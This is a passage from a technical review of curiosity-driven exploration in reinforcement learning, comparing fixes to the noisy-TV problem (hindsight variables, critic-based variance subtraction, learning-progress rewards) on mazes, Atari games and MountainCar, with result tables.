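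### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues have the model explain the outcome after it is known, instead of estimating the amount of noise. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed another number, which makes the loss unsurprising. Someone who didn't understand the game could not explain the loss even then.

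In their method, a network called the generator sees the whole transition and produces a hindsight variable z. A second network, f, tries to reconstruct the next observation from the current one, the action and z. The reward is the expected value of

(1/λ) ‖xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, aₜ, z)‖² + log [p(z | xₜ, aₜ) / p(z)],

where x stands for an observation or its features and λ is a weight unrelated to the λ above. The second term penalises any z that contains information about the current state or the action. Without it, z could simply copy the next observation. The reconstruction would then be perfect everywhere, including in rooms the agent has never seen, and there would be no reward for exploring.

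For the television, z can represent the hidden ten-sided die. After a press, z is the channel that came up, and f reconstructs the screen from it without error. After a wait, the screen contains no information about the die, so the generator has to sample a roll at random. If it left z blank, z would reveal that the agent hadn't pressed, and the second term would be positive. Once the agent has learned both parts, the reward for another press is zero. Jarrett and colleagues proved that this holds for every transition in any environment that the networks can represent. They also proved that, for a small enough λ, the reward before that point is at least as large as what is left to learn, measured as the KL divergence between the true dynamics and the learned ones.

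They added the hindsight variable to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method whose encoder learns to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. The main test was a maze where the agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it and must pass four blocks to reach the far corner. They ran each agent three times under four conditions. RND, as before, rewards errors in copying a fixed random network.

| Noise | BYOL-Explore | With hindsight | RND |
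|---|---|---|---|
| None | whole maze | whole maze | whole maze, then loses interest |
| Blocks drift at random (depends on the state) | little beyond the second block | whole maze | whole maze |
| Layer of random pixels at a quarter of steps (independent) | worse still | similar, slightly slower to adapt | worse than with drifting blocks |
| Same layer whenever the agent does nothing (depends on the action) | trapped immediately | as without noise | badly affected |

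Jarrett and colleagues also rate earlier methods on how well they cope with noise. They rate ICM as able to handle independent noise but not noise that depends on the state or the action. The ratings draw on earlier studies, and the discussion of the maze compares only the three agents above, so the ICM rating isn't a new measurement. It is consistent with Azar and colleagues' five-room world, where a drifting object kept distracting the ICM agent. But Jarrett and colleagues also rate RND as able to handle every kind of noise, and RND did badly in the maze when the noise came on demand.

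In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the noise came from "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. Without reward from the game, BYOL-Explore made no progress, while the version with hindsight found most of the rooms. The hindsight version still found about a quarter fewer rooms than it did without sticky actions, and its score was about three quarters lower. The repair corrects the reward, but unreliable controls also make the game harder to play.

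The hindsight agent also played *Bank Heist*, which the two groups interpret differently. Jarrett and colleagues argue that exploring raises the score, because an agent has to destroy police cars and rob banks to survive long enough to see new cities. In their runs, the agent driven by curiosity alone ended up scoring more than one that also received the game's points. If they are right, the agent with the variance correction may have scored poorly because it didn't get far through the game, even though it explored each maze thoroughly. Both accounts could be true, since maze pixels crossed and cities reached are different measures of exploration.

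The method's weak point is the balance between its two terms. Some of the noise stays in the reward if z has too little capacity, but the reward misses some novelty if z carries too much information. Jarrett and colleagues found some of the second problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a room's number determines most of what the screen will show, so even a little information in z can reveal much of the outcome. In a separate check, they put a strip of random patches under the game's picture. A network given only z and the action reproduced the strip well and the game's picture badly, which suggests that z mostly encoded the noise.

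### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 idea of rewarding improvement requires a way to measure it. The simplest is to compare the model's error on a transition before and after one training step on that transition. This measure fails on the one-pixel screen. The model predicts 0.5, the pixel comes up bright, and the training step cuts the error on that outcome from 0.5 to 0.25. The agent gets a reward of 0.25 for progress, although the model has learned nothing about the next toss.

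Bhaskara and Wang included this reward in a test on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the first half always shows the same pattern of 200 pixels, and each cell in the second half shows 200 pixels set by new coin tosses at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the forward model's error on the first half, which is learnable, and averaged it over five runs.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Final error on learnable cells |
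|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 2.35 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

Their own method is in the fourth row. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how large the error on a transition will be after training, and the reward is

r = e(sₜ, aₜ) − φ_c(sₜ, aₜ),

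where e is the forward model's current error and φ_c the critic's estimate. (The subscript distinguishes the critic from the encoder φ.) For a fully learned press, the two are equal and the reward is zero. Bhaskara and Wang derive this from the model's total improvement over everything the agent has seen, but in practice it works much like subtracting a variance.

The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true level after only 400 steps, which is plausible because it is easier to learn how unpredictable a cell is than to learn its pattern. The estimate for the learnable cells also rose over about the first 500 steps, because the forward model still predicted those cells poorly too, so the estimate counted part of the novelty as noise. The noise was also confined to certain cells, so the agent could escape it by walking away, and the study had no button for the agent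 to press.

Hou and colleagues tested buttons. Their method, learning progress monitoring, compares the current forward model with the previous version of itself:

r = g(oₜ, aₜ) − log(current error).

The network g predicts the logarithm of the previous model version's expected error. The current model's error is measured on a new observation before the model trains on it, so memorising one random picture brings no reward. For the ten-channel button, both terms settle at the same value and the reward is zero. With more varied pictures, individual rewards would scatter around zero. Hou and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian noise of constant size, the reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information.

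Two of these repairs, learning progress and variance subtraction, have been compared on how quickly they stop rewarding noise, using pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 is always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps with learning progress and about 400 with variance subtraction. Until then, variance subtraction gave different rewards for the two kinds, so an agent would have preferred the random pairs for a time. In a 3D maze where standing idle brought up a random photograph, an agent using learning progress visited 1,340 of 2,176 places, more than with any other method. In the same maze without noise, learning progress came a close second.

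### Four rewards in the same valley

Three of the repairs were also tested on the noisy MountainCar task, where ICM had the largest drop. The figures are the percentage of states visited, over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise on demand | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |
| Variance subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
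| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |

Learning progress had the smallest loss, partly because it explored less to begin with. With noise, its lead over the ensemble is smaller than the standard error implied by the spread between runs. An ensemble seems about as good with noise and better without it, if there is enough compute to run one.

Variance subtraction did no better than unrepaired ICM, which is hard to reconcile with its success in MiniGrid. Hou and colleagues used their own implementation of this competing method, and its low score without noise suggests a problem that the noise didn't cause. The task is also unusually hard for any method that subtracts predicted variance. On raw observations, the random numbers produce an average squared error of about 0.67, while real movements rarely produce more than 0.01. If the predicted variance is just 2% too low, the agent still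 earns 0.013 per step from the noise, more than from almost any movement of the car. Learning progress avoids this problem because it compares the logarithms of errors, so halving an error earns ln 2, or 0.69, whether the error was large or small.

### What remains of inverse-dynamics features

None of the newer rewards uses inverse-dynamics features. The hindsight agent uses BYOL-Explore's encoder, *CIG* works with the internal states of a learned world model, and the methods of Hou and colleagues and of Bhaskara and Wang predict observations directly. These papers treat ICM mainly as a baseline to beat. Inverse models are still in use, though. For example, Ivashkov and colleagues' 2026 world model uses one to keep its features from collapsing.

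Repairs to the features and repairs to the reward could in principle be combined. Jarrett and colleagues present hindsight as an addition to any reward based on prediction error, in any feature space. Bhaskara and Wang describe ICM as a special case of their reward that assumes zero noise, and write that a critic could be trained on errors in φ just as well. Neither group tried combining the two kinds of repair.

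Combining the two repairs may be worth trying. As MountainCar shows, a repair to the reward has to be very accurate when the noise is much larger than the signal, and a φ that removed most of the noise beforehand would leave less to subtract. But the encoder would need to be stable, because the inverse loss doesn't fix the scale of φ. If all the features shrank by 1% between two updates, the squared error would fall by about 2%, and the agent would be rewarded for progress without having learned anything.
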